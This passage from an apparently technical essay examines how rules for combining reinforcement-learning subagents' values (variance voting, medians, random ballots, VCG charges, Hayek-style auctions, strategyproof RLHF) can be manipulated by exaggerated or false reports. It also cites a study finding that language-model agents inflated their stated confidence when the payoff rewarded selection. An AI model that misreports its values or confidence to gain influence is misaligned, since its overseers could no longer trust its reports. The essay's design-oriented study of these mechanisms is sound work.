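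$$\sum_s\sum_a\frac{(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s))^2}{\alpha_i^2}=nk,$$

and solving for $\alpha_i$ gives the square root of the average variance, $\sigma_i$. So variance voting is what a subagent would choose if it wanted as much influence as possible and could change only the scale of its values.

The derivation assumes that the system visits the same states however the subagents vote. In reality, the votes affect which states it visits, and those states affect the variances. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case with two equally weighted theories in which the choice never settles. If the system follows theory 2's preference at the first step, the average variances become 1,252 for theory 1 and 1,300 for theory 2. Theory 1's votes are then slightly larger, so the system switches to theory 1's preference. Because the case is symmetrical, the system then switches back, and the cycle repeats. They suggest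 that an algorithm able to randomize between the two actions would settle, but they didn't test one.

More troubling, adding an option that neither subagent wants can change the system's choice. Ecoffet and Lehman used a trolley problem in which the system can divert the trolley into one person or let it hit X people. They added a "doomsday" action worth −300 to the utilitarian subagent and −10 to the deontological one. The system never chose doomsday, but in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley, it now did nothing, as the deontological subagent preferred. Doomsday raises the variance of the utilitarian values far more than that of the deontological ones, so dividing each subagent's values by their spread shrinks the utilitarian vote on every other action.

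The same thing can happen to B. Suppose the running example has a fourth option, worth −10 to A and −100 to B. A's standard deviation (the square root of the variance) rises from 4.1 to 7.5, and B's rises from 3.9 to 45.7. A's preference for Left over Middle now contributes 0.29 to the weighted total, and B's opposite preference contributes 0.07. Left therefore wins, and B gets 0 instead of 7 because of an option that both subagents consider the worst.

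The designer could delete any option that every subagent likes less than some alternative. Ecoffet and Lehman reply that this fails as soon as a third theory favours doomsday, even if that theory has very little credence. They connect the problem to Arrow's impossibility theorem. As they state it, a voting system that doesn't use chance must be a dictatorship if it always respects unanimous preferences and adding an option never changes its choice among the others. Variance voting respects unanimity and is not a dictatorship, so irrelevant options must sometimes affect it.

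In the four-option example, B could get Middle back by reporting the terrible option as worth 0 instead of −100. So under variance voting, a subagent that could choose its report would sometimes gain by *understating* a preference.

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson objects that variance normalization can prescribe a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory. This can happen if the exchange rate between theories changes from one choice to the next. Theory A might gain one point while theory B loses three, and then B might gain one point while A loses three, leaving both two points worse off. Ecoffet and Lehman's version offers some protection because it uses a single variance per theory for all the states the system visits. Once those variances settle, the system maximizes one fixed weighted sum of rewards. If it succeeds,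 no other policy in that environment can be better for every subagent.

### What rescaling does to an exaggeration

Variance voting handles one kind of exaggeration very well in the original three-option example. The table shows the weighted totals after normalization, with B honest throughout.

| A's report | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 0 (honest) | 0.00 | **0.28** | −0.29 |
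| 100, 60, 0 | 0.00 | **0.28** | −0.29 |
| 10, 0, 0 | **0.16** | −0.19 | 0.04 |

Multiplying every number in A's report by ten also multiplies its standard deviation by ten, so the votes stay the same and Middle still wins. Ecoffet and Lehman confirmed this in training. When they made the deontological penalty for diverting the trolley ten times larger, the decisions changed under a plain weighted sum but not under variance voting.

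Ignoring scale is a drawback if the units really are comparable. If A had ten times as much at stake, a designer might want Left to win, but variance voting would still choose Middle. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore recommend first adding up the theories that share a scale, then normalizing only between the resulting groups.

Normalization doesn't correct the report 10, 0, 0. By reporting Middle as worth 0, A has changed the relative spacing of its values, and no shift or stretch can turn 10, 0, 0 back into 10, 6, 0. Left wins, as it did under the plain sum. Any report for Middle below about 3.9 is enough to make Left win. Under the plain sum the threshold was about 4.3, so normalizing makes this manipulation only slightly harder.

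The derivation from a voting budget ruled out such reports by assumption, since it allowed only shifts and stretches of the true Q-values. The training that produced those values keeps their relative spacing accurate, but it corrects some errors much more reliably than others. Suppose A's estimate for Left is 20 by accident. Under the plain weighted sum, Left wins, A receives 10, and the estimate falls. Once it drops below about 11.7, Middle wins again. Now suppose A's estimate for Middle is 0 by accident. Left wins every time, so the system never tries Middle and A never learns that it is worth 6. The result is the same 10, 0, 0 report that a strategic A would submit. To correct it, the system has to try actions that are not currently winning. Ecoffet and Lehman's system did this by acting at random 10% of the time at first, then less often as training went on.

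### When the values were not trained to be accurate

Reading the values works best when one designer trains every subagent on its own rewards, and is less convincing when the subagents come from different authors. Simpkins and Isbell want programmers to be able to reuse each other's modules, and they note that past modular systems mostly avoided the problem of units because a single team wrote all the modules. Someone who installs another author's module can read its values without knowing what they measure. The author may also want the module to prevail over its rivals, even if the module itself has no such motive.

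In their own system, Arbi-Q, an arbitrator with a separate reward learns which module to follow in each state, and the system takes that module's favourite action. It doesn't use the size of the modules' values, and making the wolf module's rewards ten times larger did not hurt the rabbit's performance. But in the running example, such an arbitrator could choose only Left or Right, since Middle is neither subagent's favourite.

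The argument is even weaker if the designer trains the subagents based on the joint outcome. In Nash voting, for instance, each subagent learns whichever votes bring it reward, so reading those votes reveals only its strategy. The same concern arises if the gradient, the signal that adjusts a network's parameters during training, flows from the joint decision's payoff back into a subagent's report.

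Even after cooperative training, there may be no true value to read from a subagent. *ICMAPE* (2026) describes a method for teams of agents that explore together. The method fits a value for each agent so that the agents' separate choices add up to the best joint action. The paper describes these values as learned approximations rather than the agents' true value functions. If training checks only the total, many sets of reports fit equally well. In the running example, A could report 10, 11.7 and 7.4 while B reported only zeros. The weighted totals would be the same as with honest reports, apart from rounding, but neither subagent's report would show what it wants.

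Selection can undermine the argument even if every subagent learns by local Sarsa. Suppose a designer trains many copies of A, each of which values Left and Right correctly but estimates Middle with a random error of standard deviation 1. About 4 copies in 100 will value Middle below 4.3. These copies make Left win and collect 10 when paired with an honest B under the plain sum, while the others collect 6. A designer who keeps the highest-scoring copies will therefore keep the ones that undervalue Middle, even though training rewarded only accurate prediction.

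## Combination rules that exaggeration cannot move

The copies of A that undervalue Middle do better than accurate copies only because the weighted sum rewards their error. Under a strategyproof rule they would do no better than the accurate ones, so selection would not favour them. The designer also wouldn't need to know who trained the subagents or what units they were trained in. But strategyproof rules ignore most of what a report contains, sometimes including the information that shows which action is best.

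### Majority votes and medians

A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, but it ignores how strongly each subagent prefers its choice. With two subagents, the one with more weight always wins, but with three or more of similar weight, no single subagent controls the outcome.

Majority voting can produce a bad result even when every subagent votes honestly. Suppose three subagents vote on three proposals. Each proposal is worth 1 to two of them and −3 to the third, and a different subagent loses each time. Every proposal passes by two votes to one, and every subagent ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, though rejecting all three would have given each 0. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) warns that voting on narrow decisions separately can produce a sequence that everyone likes less than some other sequence. Bundling the decisions into a single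 vote avoids this, but three yes-or-no proposals make eight possible packages, and with more than two outcomes the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again.

Taking the median resists exaggeration when the decision is a single quantity and preferences over it are single-peaked. Suppose three subagents share control of a vehicle's speed, and their favourite speeds are 20, 30 and 60 km/h. If the system averages their reports, honest reports give about 37 km/h, and the third subagent can get exactly 60 by reporting 130. If all three exaggerate, their reports end up at the limits of whatever range the designer allows. The median of the honest reports is 30, and it stays at 30 if the third subagent reports 130.

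When the outcome is the median report, a subagent with single-peaked preferences cannot gain by misreporting its favourite. If its favourite is the median, it already gets that outcome. If its favourite lies above the median, reporting any other value above the median changes nothing, and reporting a value below it either changes nothing or lowers the outcome, moving it further from the favourite. Single-peaked preferences guarantee that this is worse for the subagent. The same argument holds in reverse for a favourite below the median.

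Hervé Moulin, in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980), showed that a designer can also add fixed votes before taking the median. When preferences are single-peaked on a line, rules of this form are the only strategyproof ones that use just the reported favourites and treat all participants alike.

In the running example, adding a fixed vote lets the compromise win. With the options ordered Left, Middle, Right, a weighted median always picks A's vote, because A has more than half the weight. If the designer instead counts A and B equally and adds one fixed vote for Middle, the votes are Left, Middle and Right, and the median is Middle. A can't improve on this, since voting for Middle changes nothing and voting for Right makes Right win. B can't either, since voting for Middle changes nothing and voting for Left makes Left win. The weighted total is the full 6.45.

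But this result depended on the designer putting the extra vote in the right place. The rule selects the compromise even when it is a poor one. If A's values were 10, 1, 0 and B's were 0, 1, 9, Middle would still win with a weighted total of 1, although Left would have given 5.5.

### The median of scores is not strategyproof

Exaggeration can still change which action is chosen if the rule takes the median score for each action and picks the action with the highest median, even though medians resist outliers. An example with three subagents and two actions is enough to show this.

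| | First | Second | Third | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action x | 10 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Action y | 7 | 5 | 10 | **7** |
| Action y, after the first subagent misreports | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

With honest reports, y wins with a median score of 7 to x's 6. If the first subagent cuts its score for y from 7 to 0, the median for y drops to 5, so x wins and the first subagent gets 10 instead of 7.

Moulin's argument fails here because the first subagent has no single-peaked preference over y's median score. It wants that score below x's, and the lower the better, rather than close to 7. The median does block one kind of exaggeration, since raising its score for x from 10 to 1,000 would achieve nothing, but lowering its score for y still works. A simple majority vote would have been safe, because the second and third subagents both prefer y, so y would win however the first voted.

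### Drawing a ballot

Random dictatorship, also called random ballot, works with any number of options and makes no assumption about the shape of preferences. A subagent's report affects the result only if its ballot is drawn, and then naming anything other than its true favourite gives it a worse outcome.

In the running example, the draw never picks Middle, and the weighted total averages 0.55 × 5.5 + 0.45 × 4.05, or about 4.85. That is a quarter below the 6.45 that honest reports to a weighted sum would give. Always obeying A would give 5.5, so giving B a proportional chance lowers the total further.

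The loss from the draw can be larger. Ecoffet and Lehman give a case in which one theory values three actions at 0, 99 and 100 and another values them at 100, 99 and 0. With equal credences, the draw has an expected value of 50 under each theory. It never selects the second action, which both theories value at 99. Ecoffet and Lehman cite a 2009 design by Sewell, MacKay and McLean that also uses chance but can reach such compromises. Gibbard's 1977 theorem implies that no such rule can be strategyproof if it also never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other.

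No draw is necessary when the system is allocating something it can divide. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss donors who are unsure which moral theory is right and who split their money among the recommended charities in proportion to their credence. A system could divide computing time or a budget among its subagents in the same way, and a subagent couldn't enlarge its share by reporting inflated values. The method doesn't work for a choice between Left and Right, because the system has to take one or the other.

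### Bargaining before the draw

Newberry and Ord base a model of moral decision-making on the random ballot and try to restore the compromises that the random ballot loses. The model uses an imagined parliament, an idea Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 and developed with Ord. A person who is unsure about ethics gives each moral theory delegates in proportion to her credence in it. Newberry and Ord favour a voting method they call proportional chances voting. The delegates negotiate and then cast one vote each, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

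In their example, Kira chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and so favours the pie, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams and favours the linguine, 10% in one that counts all animals and favours the curry, and 20% in one that only forbids pork. Few delegates rank the curry first, but none strongly objects to it. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, because every delegate has a reason to keep the option they most dislike out of the lottery.

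To check this with numbers, suppose that in the running example A has 55 delegates and B has 45, and every delegate votes as its side directs. The table gives the expected value to A, then to B.

| | B's delegates vote Middle | B's delegates vote Right |
|---|---|---|
| A's delegates vote Middle | 6, 7 | 3.3, 7.9 |
| A's delegates vote Left | 8.2, 3.15 | 5.5, 4.05 |

Both sides are better off if everyone votes for Middle than if everyone votes for their favourite. But each side does better by breaking the deal, whatever the other does, because under a strategyproof rule voting for one's favourite is always best. So the parliament can reach Middle only if deals are binding.

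Even when deals are binding, a subagent can gain by exaggerating while it bargains. Suppose A claims that Middle is worth only 5 to it. A unanimous vote for Middle then looks worse for A than no deal, which is worth 5.5, so B has to let at least ten of A's delegates vote for Left. With exactly ten, A gets 6.4 instead of 6 and B gets 6.3 instead of 7. The weighted total falls only slightly, from 6.45 to about 6.36.

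Newberry and Ord propose that the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, while the option with the most votes actually wins, because they don't want a lottery to pick an option with almost no support. They admit that real politicians would see through this, but we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. In a footnote, they suggest dealing with misrepresented preferences in the same way. But the designer of a learning system can't stipulate what its subagents will learn. If training rewards A for actual outcomes, A can discover that the largest bloc always wins, and its 55 delegates will vote for Left.

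### Repeated draws and disastrous actions

A more serious objection to random ballots is that a fringe subagent may eventually win a draw and do something irreversible. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine an action that shuts down the internet forever. It is terrible according to theories with 99.9% of the credence, but a theory that rejects all technology, with the remaining 0.1%, favours it. If the system draws a ballot at every step, the chance that it has taken this action is about 63% after 1,000 steps and over 99% after 5,000.

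The system can keep the risk at 0.1% by drawing only once, before deployment, and following the chosen subagent's policy from then on. A single draw also removes the illusion of control. Local Q-learning computes a subagent's values as if that subagent will choose all later actions, which is true of the one that wins the draw, so its values are accurate.

Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would work in practice. Many teams may deploy many agents, each with its own draw, and the system seems to need a new draw every time a designer revises the credences. A designer can partly solve the second problem by keeping the original random number and changing only the range of numbers assigned to each theory. If the fringe theory always has the lowest range, its chance of ever being selected equals the highest credence it ever has, and does not grow with each revision. This doesn't help when teams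 don't coordinate. A single draw also makes the outcome all or nothing, with a 45% chance that A would get its way in none of the system's decisions.

### Strategic labelers

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents the most developed attempt at a strategyproof rule for a learning system. The participants are human labelers, who compare pairs of a model's outputs and may answer falsely to push the model towards their own views.

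In the paper's model there are $k$ labelers. A known function $\phi$ describes each action $a$ in situation $s$ by $d$ numerical features, and labeler $i$ values the action at $\langle\theta_i,\phi(s,a)\rangle$, a sum of the features weighted by the labeler's personal weights $\theta_i$. Each labeler compares $n$ fixed pairs. An honest labeler prefers the first item with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_0}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}},$$

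where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the two items' values to that labeler. The answers are therefore noisy, and more consistent when the difference in value is large. A strategic labeler chooses false weights and answers as if they were real. The designer wants the policy with the highest average value across labelers, and each labeler wants the policy with the highest value by their own weights.

The paper proves that one liar can do enormous damage under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that adds up the labelers' estimated rewards. To put numbers on its construction, suppose eleven labelers judge two actions with three features, and weight vectors and feature vectors have length at most 1. Ten labelers care only about the first feature, with weight 0.1 each. The first action has almost 1 of that feature and nothing else, so it is worth about 1 in total across all labelers. The eleventh labeler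 cares only about the second feature. The second action has 0.01 of that feature, plus almost 1 of the third, which nobody cares about.

With honest answers, the first action wins. But if the eleventh labeler claims to care only about the third feature, with the maximum weight of 1, the second action wins narrowly. That labeler gains 0.01, while the total value falls from about 1 to 0.01. (The paper defines welfare as an average but uses the total in this proof. The loss is about 99% either way.) The lie succeeds because the honest labelers use only a tenth of the permitted scale, much as A could force Left in the capped contest by using its full range.

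Strategyproof methods are safe from this, but the paper proves that with $k$ labelers, none can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, even with unlimited data. The proof turns a voting problem into a labeling problem by giving each action its own feature, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. For example, suppose the method always follows labeler 1, who values one action at 1 and another at just under 1. All the others value the second action at 1 and the first at almost nothing. The method picks the first action, for a total welfare of about 1, when the second would have given almost $k$.

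Randomizing the rule doesn't improve the bound. In a case like Dutta and colleagues' 1,000 voters, each voter has a different favourite, but all share a second choice that is almost as good. A random ballot never selects that second choice. A rule that draws two options and holds a vote between them might select it, but if many options could have been the shared second choice, the draw will rarely include the right one. These are worst cases. For two participants the bound is one half, and in the running example the random ballot keeps three quarters.

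### The pessimistic median

To escape the bound, the paper restricts the problem. It assumes that the average feature values that policies can produce form a box, which means that the system can set each feature high or low without affecting what it can do with the others. Its algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), then has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from their answers.
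2. Around each estimate, form a set of weights that are also plausible given the data.
3. For every way of choosing one plausible set of weights per labeler, take the median weight on each feature separately.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

Using the median of the reported weights on each feature is exactly strategyproof when those weights are known perfectly. If the possible feature values form a box, the best policy pushes a feature to its maximum when its median weight is positive and to its minimum when it is negative. Each feature is therefore decided by a majority vote between up and down, and the size of a labeler's weight has no effect.

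The x-and-y example shows why the method needs the box. If each action has its own feature, a subagent's weights are its scores for the actions. Taking the median of each weight and choosing the action with the highest median is then the same rule that the first subagent manipulated. Choosing x means not choosing y, so the system can't set the two features independently. The same is true of Left, Middle and Right.

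Real data is noisy, and estimation errors can flip the sign of a median, which makes some misreports profitable. The paper bounds the profit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, labeler $i$ gains no more than

$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly the labeler's comparisons cover the features that *any* policy might produce. Covering the best policy isn't enough, because a lie could steer the system to a very different one. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

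If everyone is honest, the average welfare falls short of the optimum by at most

$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}+c\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the worst labeler's data covers the best policy. The first term reflects the use of a median instead of a mean, and shrinks as labelers join. The second reflects estimation error and grows with $k$: if the number of labelers doubles, each has to answer about four times as many questions to keep it level.

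The first term looks too optimistic. It relies on a lemma that the median of the labelers' weights approaches their mean as the number of labelers grows, which is true for symmetric distributions but not for skewed ones. Suppose 60% of labelers put a weight of −1 on a feature and 40% put +10 on it. The median is −1 and the mean is 3.4, however many labelers there are. The algorithm therefore pushes the feature down, which lowers average welfare. This is a common drawback of majority voting, and more data won't remove it.

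The paper also shows that a labeler who wants a feature high can never benefit from claiming to want it low, but may benefit from overstating how much they want it, because a larger weight makes estimation errors less likely to flip the sign. The paper argues that this exaggeration does no harm, and its welfare guarantee covers labelers who do it.

Later work has mostly aimed for less than full strategyproofness. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls that standard too restrictive and instead limits how much a group can gain by misreporting in equilibrium, leaving tighter limits to future research. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that ordinary training on human comparisons implicitly uses the Borda rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) builds on this finding and suggests replacing Borda with rules that are harder to manipulate, such as ones that elect any option that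 beats every other head to head. With three or more options, those rules are still open to some manipulation.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) has a sharper result about the standard method. For almost any true weights, a labeler who answers as if every weight were multiplied by the same factor does better the larger that factor is, so there is no best report. This happens because the method treats consistent answers as a sign of strong preference. A labeler who mildly prefers one answer might honestly choose it 60% of the time, but would have more influence by choosing it 95% of the time, and more still at 99%. A and B escalated without limit in the same way under the plain weighted sum.

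### From labelers to subagents

None of these proofs depends on the labelers being human. The $1/k$ bound also applies to $k$ subagents that report values, and the remedy does too if the system's decision splits into independent features. Subagents can submit their weights directly instead of answering noisy comparisons. The median rule is then exactly strategyproof, and the units a programmer chose for a subagent's rewards no longer matter.

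It also seems reasonable to assume that at least some machines will exploit the rule. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asked language-model agents to restate their confidence in a fixed answer under different payoff rules. It found that they reported confidence 0.218 higher on average when the payoff depended only on selection than in a neutral repetition.

The welfare guarantee transfers less well to modular systems. It needs many labelers, but a modular system may have only two or three subagents, and with so few, a median approximates a sum poorly. A subagent's Q-values also depend on later reports, so a rule that is strategyproof for one decision may not be strategyproof for a sequence of decisions.

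Subagents with no reason to lie may still not learn to be honest. Suppose three subagents learn to vote by trial and error, and early in training all of them happen to vote for Left although all prefer Right. None can change the result by switching alone, so none gets a better reward for an honest vote, and they may keep voting for Left. A random ballot avoids this problem because every ballot has some chance of deciding the outcome, so an honest one gets a higher reward on average. But under a random ballot, subagents learn only to name their favourite. A would get the same reward for reporting 10, 6, 0 or 10, 0, 0, so a designer could not later learn from A's reports how much A valued Middle.

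## Making subagents pay for influence

Without payments, a strategyproof rule has to ignore how strongly each subagent prefers one action to another. If the designer can charge each subagent for the effect of its report on the others, the weighted sum becomes strategyproof. It still selects actions the same way, so Middle wins in the running example.

### The externality charge

The charge equals the loss that a subagent's presence causes the others. A's charge is the highest total the others could get if A were absent, minus the total they get from the action the system takes. Economists call the highest-total rule combined with this charge the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed it between 1961 and 1973.

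In weighted units, where each value is multiplied by the subagent's weight, A's values for Left, Middle and Right are 5.5, 3.3 and 0, and B's are 0, 3.15 and 4.05. Middle wins when both subagents take part. Without A, Right would win and B would get 4.05 instead of 3.15, so A pays 0.90. Without B, Left would win and A would get 5.5 instead of 3.3, so B pays 2.20.

| A's report (B honest) | Winner | Value to A | A's charge | A's net gain |
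|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 0 (honest) | Middle | 3.30 | 0.90 | **2.40** |
| 20, 12, 0 | Left | 5.50 | 4.05 | 1.45 |
| 0, 0, 10 | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By exaggerating, A gains 2.20 in value but pays 3.15 more. B has even less reason to exaggerate, because forcing Right would turn the net gain of 0.95 it gets from being honest into a loss of 1.45.

A short proof shows that honesty is always best. Let $v_i(a)$ be subagent $i$'s true value for action $a$ and $r_j(a)$ be subagent $j$'s report, both in weighted units. If the system takes action $a$, subagent $i$'s value minus its charge is

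$$v_i(a)+\sum_{j\neq i} r_j(a)\;-\;\max_b\sum_{j\neq i} r_j(b).$$

The last term depends only on the others' reports, so subagent $i$ can't change it. Subagent $i$ therefore does best when the system picks the action that maximizes the sum of the first two terms. The system maximizes $r_i(a)+\sum_{j\neq i} r_j(a)$, which equals that sum if $i$ reports its true values, so $i$ can't do better than reporting honestly, whether or not the others do.

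*Mechanisms with Payments*, a chapter on the mathematics of such rules, notes that the proof still works if we replace the last term with any other quantity that $i$ can't influence. The externality version has the further advantages of never paying a subagent and never leaving an honest subagent with nonnegative values at a net loss. But the proof covers only one subagent at a time, so it offers no protection against subagents that coordinate their reports.

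The charge depends on which action wins, not on the size of A's numbers. If A reports 11, 6, 0, Middle still wins and A still pays 0.90. A learner that always faces the same B therefore has no reason to prefer exact reports to slightly false ones. Small errors start to reduce its payoff only when it faces a variety of opponents.

### Which rules a designer can price

Adding up weighted values is almost the only kind of rule that payments can make strategyproof. Kevin Roberts proved this in 1979, for choices among a finite number of options. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state the conditions: there are at least three options, each participant's values may be any real numbers, and every option wins for some combination of values. If some scheme of payments makes a rule without chance strategyproof, then the rule picks

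$$\arg\max_a\Big[\sum_i\lambda_i v_i(a)-\kappa(a)\Big],$$

where $v_i(a)$ now stands for the unweighted value. The weights $\lambda_i$ are fixed, none is negative and at least one is positive. The number $\kappa(a)$ is a fixed handicap for option $a$. The running example has weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and no handicaps.

This lets a designer favour one subagent or handicap a risky action. The designer can also set every weight but one to zero, which again makes one subagent a dictator. But with three or more options and unrestricted values, no charge can make honesty optimal under variance voting, because its weights aren't fixed and depend on the spread of each subagent's own values. Choosing the action with the highest median score fails for a similar reason.

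The designer therefore has to decide how to convert between the subagents' units before they report. The charge can't correct a poor choice of units. If A honestly reports 20, 12, 0 because its units are smaller, Left wins and A pays 4.05 for an outcome worth 11 to it in weighted units.

Roberts' theorem requires unbounded values, but a subagent whose rewards lie in a fixed range has bounded Q-values. Mishra and Sen show that this can matter, using an example in which two participants have values between 0 and 1 for options $a$, $b$ and $c$. The rule adds up the values, with a handicap of 1.5 on $a$, except that $c$ wins whenever the first participant prefers $c$ to $b$ by at least 0.5 and the second prefers $b$ to $c$ by at least 0.5, even if the second participant's preference is much stronger. Suitable payments make honesty optimal under this rule, although it is not a weighted sum.

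However, the exception favours $c$ over $b$ by name. Mishra and Sen prove that if a rule treats all options alike and payments can make it strategyproof, it must be a weighted sum, even if the values lie within a bounded range. So bounded Q-values give the designer little extra choice of rules unless there is a reason to favour particular actions.

### What a learned subagent pays with

A learned subagent has no money, so a "payment" is a number that the designer subtracts from its training reward. The charge lowers the reward for reports that harm the other subagents more than they benefit the subagent making them. Reinforcement learning then makes those reports less likely, even if the subagent doesn't understand the charge or want to avoid it.

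The charge has to be in the same units as the reward it reduces. A's weighted charge of 0.90 becomes 0.90/0.55, or about 1.64, in A's own units. An honest A then gets 6 − 1.64 = 4.36, while an A that exaggerates to get Left gets 10 − 7.36 = 2.64.

The designer also needs to keep the charge out of the values that the subagent reports. If A learns to predict its reward after charges and reports those predictions, it will submit about 4.36 for Middle instead of 6. The combination rule would then count B's losses twice, once in B's report and again in A's.

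Charges work for selection as well as for training. If the designer subtracts them from each copy's score before comparing copies of A, an honest copy scores higher than one that doubles its numbers, and copies that accidentally undervalue Middle lose their advantage. Charges don't work when a designer installs somebody else's finished module and neither retrains nor selects it, because there is no reward or score to subtract them from.

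Human participants often object to such mechanisms because the money has to go somewhere. A and B together pay 3.10 of the 6.45 that Middle is worth. If the designer returns this money in a way that depends on their reports, honesty may no longer be optimal. This problem doesn't arise with learned subagents, because the payment is a number subtracted from a training signal and takes nothing from anyone.

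If the subagents act for paying customers, the payment can also be real money. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023) let advertisers bid for influence over a jointly written text. Each advertiser submits one bid and supplies a language model, which gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). One of their rules averages the probabilities in proportion to the bids, so bids of 3 and 1 give the first model three quarters of the weight. They show that a version of second-price payment works with this rule, but not with a similar one that averages logarithms of probabilities. The scheme assumes that the advertisers' models are honest. Suppose two advertisers bid equally, and one wants a certain token 60% of the time while the other never wants it. With honest models, the token has a 30% chance. If the first advertiser's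 model gave it a probability of 100% instead, the chance would rise to 50%, closer to the 60% that advertiser wants.

### From the bucket brigade to Hayek

An externality charge is harder to calculate for a sequence of decisions than for a single one. The designer would have to know how well the other subagents would have done over the whole future without A. Calculating every subagent's charge this way could mean training an extra policy for each one, with that subagent left out. Much older work in machine learning avoids this by letting the parts of a system pay each other at each step.

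Making subagents pay for influence began with the bucket brigade, an algorithm Holland designed for systems of many simple rules (*Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, 1985). Each rule has a condition, a message that it posts when active, and a number called its strength, which records how useful the rule has been. When several rules have their conditions met, each bids a fraction of its strength, with more specific rules bidding a larger fraction, and the highest bidders become active. The winners pay their bids to the rules whose messages allowed them to act. When the environment gives a reward, the rules active at that moment share it.

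Having to pay its bids keeps a rule from overbidding for long. For example, a rule that bids one eighth of its strength and earns 10 each time it wins settles at a strength of 80, where it pays 10 and receives 10. At a strength of 160, it would bid 20 and lose 10 on the deal, so its next bid would be lower. Holland describes a similar decline for a parasitic rule, which posts a message that attracts payment from a later rule without bringing about the situation in which that rule can act. The parasitic rule keeps paying its own bids, but later rules often don't pay it, so it eventually becomes too weak to compete.

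Rewards travel backwards slowly under this scheme. After one repetition of a sequence, only the rules just before the reward have gained anything, and a rule $n$ steps earlier gains only after about $n$ repetitions. Holland's remedy was a general rule that stays active for the whole sequence and can pass reward back to the earliest rule as soon as the sequence repeats.

Eric Baum thought that the payments needed stricter accounting. In his system Hayek, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, small computer programs trade the right to act. The abstract of Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* describes a market price that becomes an estimate of the future reward from using a given program. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) criticize Holland's version because many rules are active together and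 share the reward, so a rule can profit simply by being active at the right moment, even if its action does harm.

Hayek instead auctions the whole world to one program at a time. Each program estimates the value of the state it would produce, and bids that amount or its wealth, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, acts, and collects any reward along with the next winner's bid. A program that bids 20 for the world and can resell it for only 10 loses 10 every time it wins. The system deletes a program when its wealth falls below its starting capital, and rich programs create mutated copies of themselves.

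Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek on Blocks World, a task that requires copying a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. Hayek learned to solve almost all random problems with stacks of 200 blocks, while the competing methods they tried could handle stacks of at most eight. When they changed the auction so that a program's chance of winning was proportional to its bid, Hayek never solved problems with more than six blocks. When they broke the conservation of money, so that a program could receive more than another had paid, the programs learned to exploit the free money instead of solving the problem. These results are about 25 years old and are weak evidence of how Hayek would compare with current methods, but the control experiments show how much it depended on its payment rules.

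*Economy of Minds* (2026), by Qi, Qu and colleagues, revives the design with language-model agents that share one frozen model and differ only in their prompts. As in Hayek, the winner pays its bid to the previous winner, and bankrupt agents disappear. On a set of mathematics problems, a population built on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, improved from 15.9% correct to as much as 57.0%. The official score for the same model working alone, without the limits imposed on these agents, is 51.9%.

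An agent in this system can't learn to exaggerate, because its bid never changes. But every new agent, whatever its abilities, starts by bidding slightly more than its first competitors, so that the system tests it at least once. Newcomers that bid too much drop out only by losing wealth. Qi and colleagues switch off the payments after training, when the surviving agents and their bids stay fixed.

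### The cloned Vickrey society

In all of these systems the winner pays its own bid, so the most profitable bid isn't the true value. A program that can earn 10 from a position while its nearest rival bids 6 should bid just over 6. Vickrey's solution for a single item is to charge the winner the second-highest bid, which makes bidding one's true value always best. This is the externality charge for an auction, since without the winner the item would have gone to the next bidder.

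Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to sequences of decisions. Each agent stands for one action, and the highest bidder at each step carries out its action. In state $s_t$, the winner $i$ receives

$$U_i=\underbrace{r(s_t,i)+\gamma\max_k b^k_{s_{t+1}}}_{\text{reward plus the next winning bid}}-\underbrace{\max_{j\neq i}b^j_{s_t}}_{\text{second-highest bid now}},$$

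where $r$ is the reward from the environment, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $b^k_s$ is agent $k$'s bid in state $s$. Losers receive nothing. The first part is what it's worth to win, and it depends on how much the next winner bids for the resulting state.

Chang and colleagues show that it is a Nash equilibrium for each agent to bid the optimal Q-value of its action. If all later agents bid this way, the first part of the formula is exactly that Q-value, and the second-price rule makes it the best bid. The system then always takes the optimal action. Honesty is no longer a dominant strategy, because what an agent should bid depends on what later agents will bid. (If the number of steps is fixed in advance, honesty is dominant at the last step, and working backwards singles out the honest equilibrium.)

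Other equilibria can be very bad. Suppose one agent's action is worth 1 and another's is worth 2, but the first agent bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays nothing and gains 1. To win, the second would have to bid more than 100 and pay 100 for something worth 2. Neither can gain by changing its bid, so the system keeps taking the worse action.

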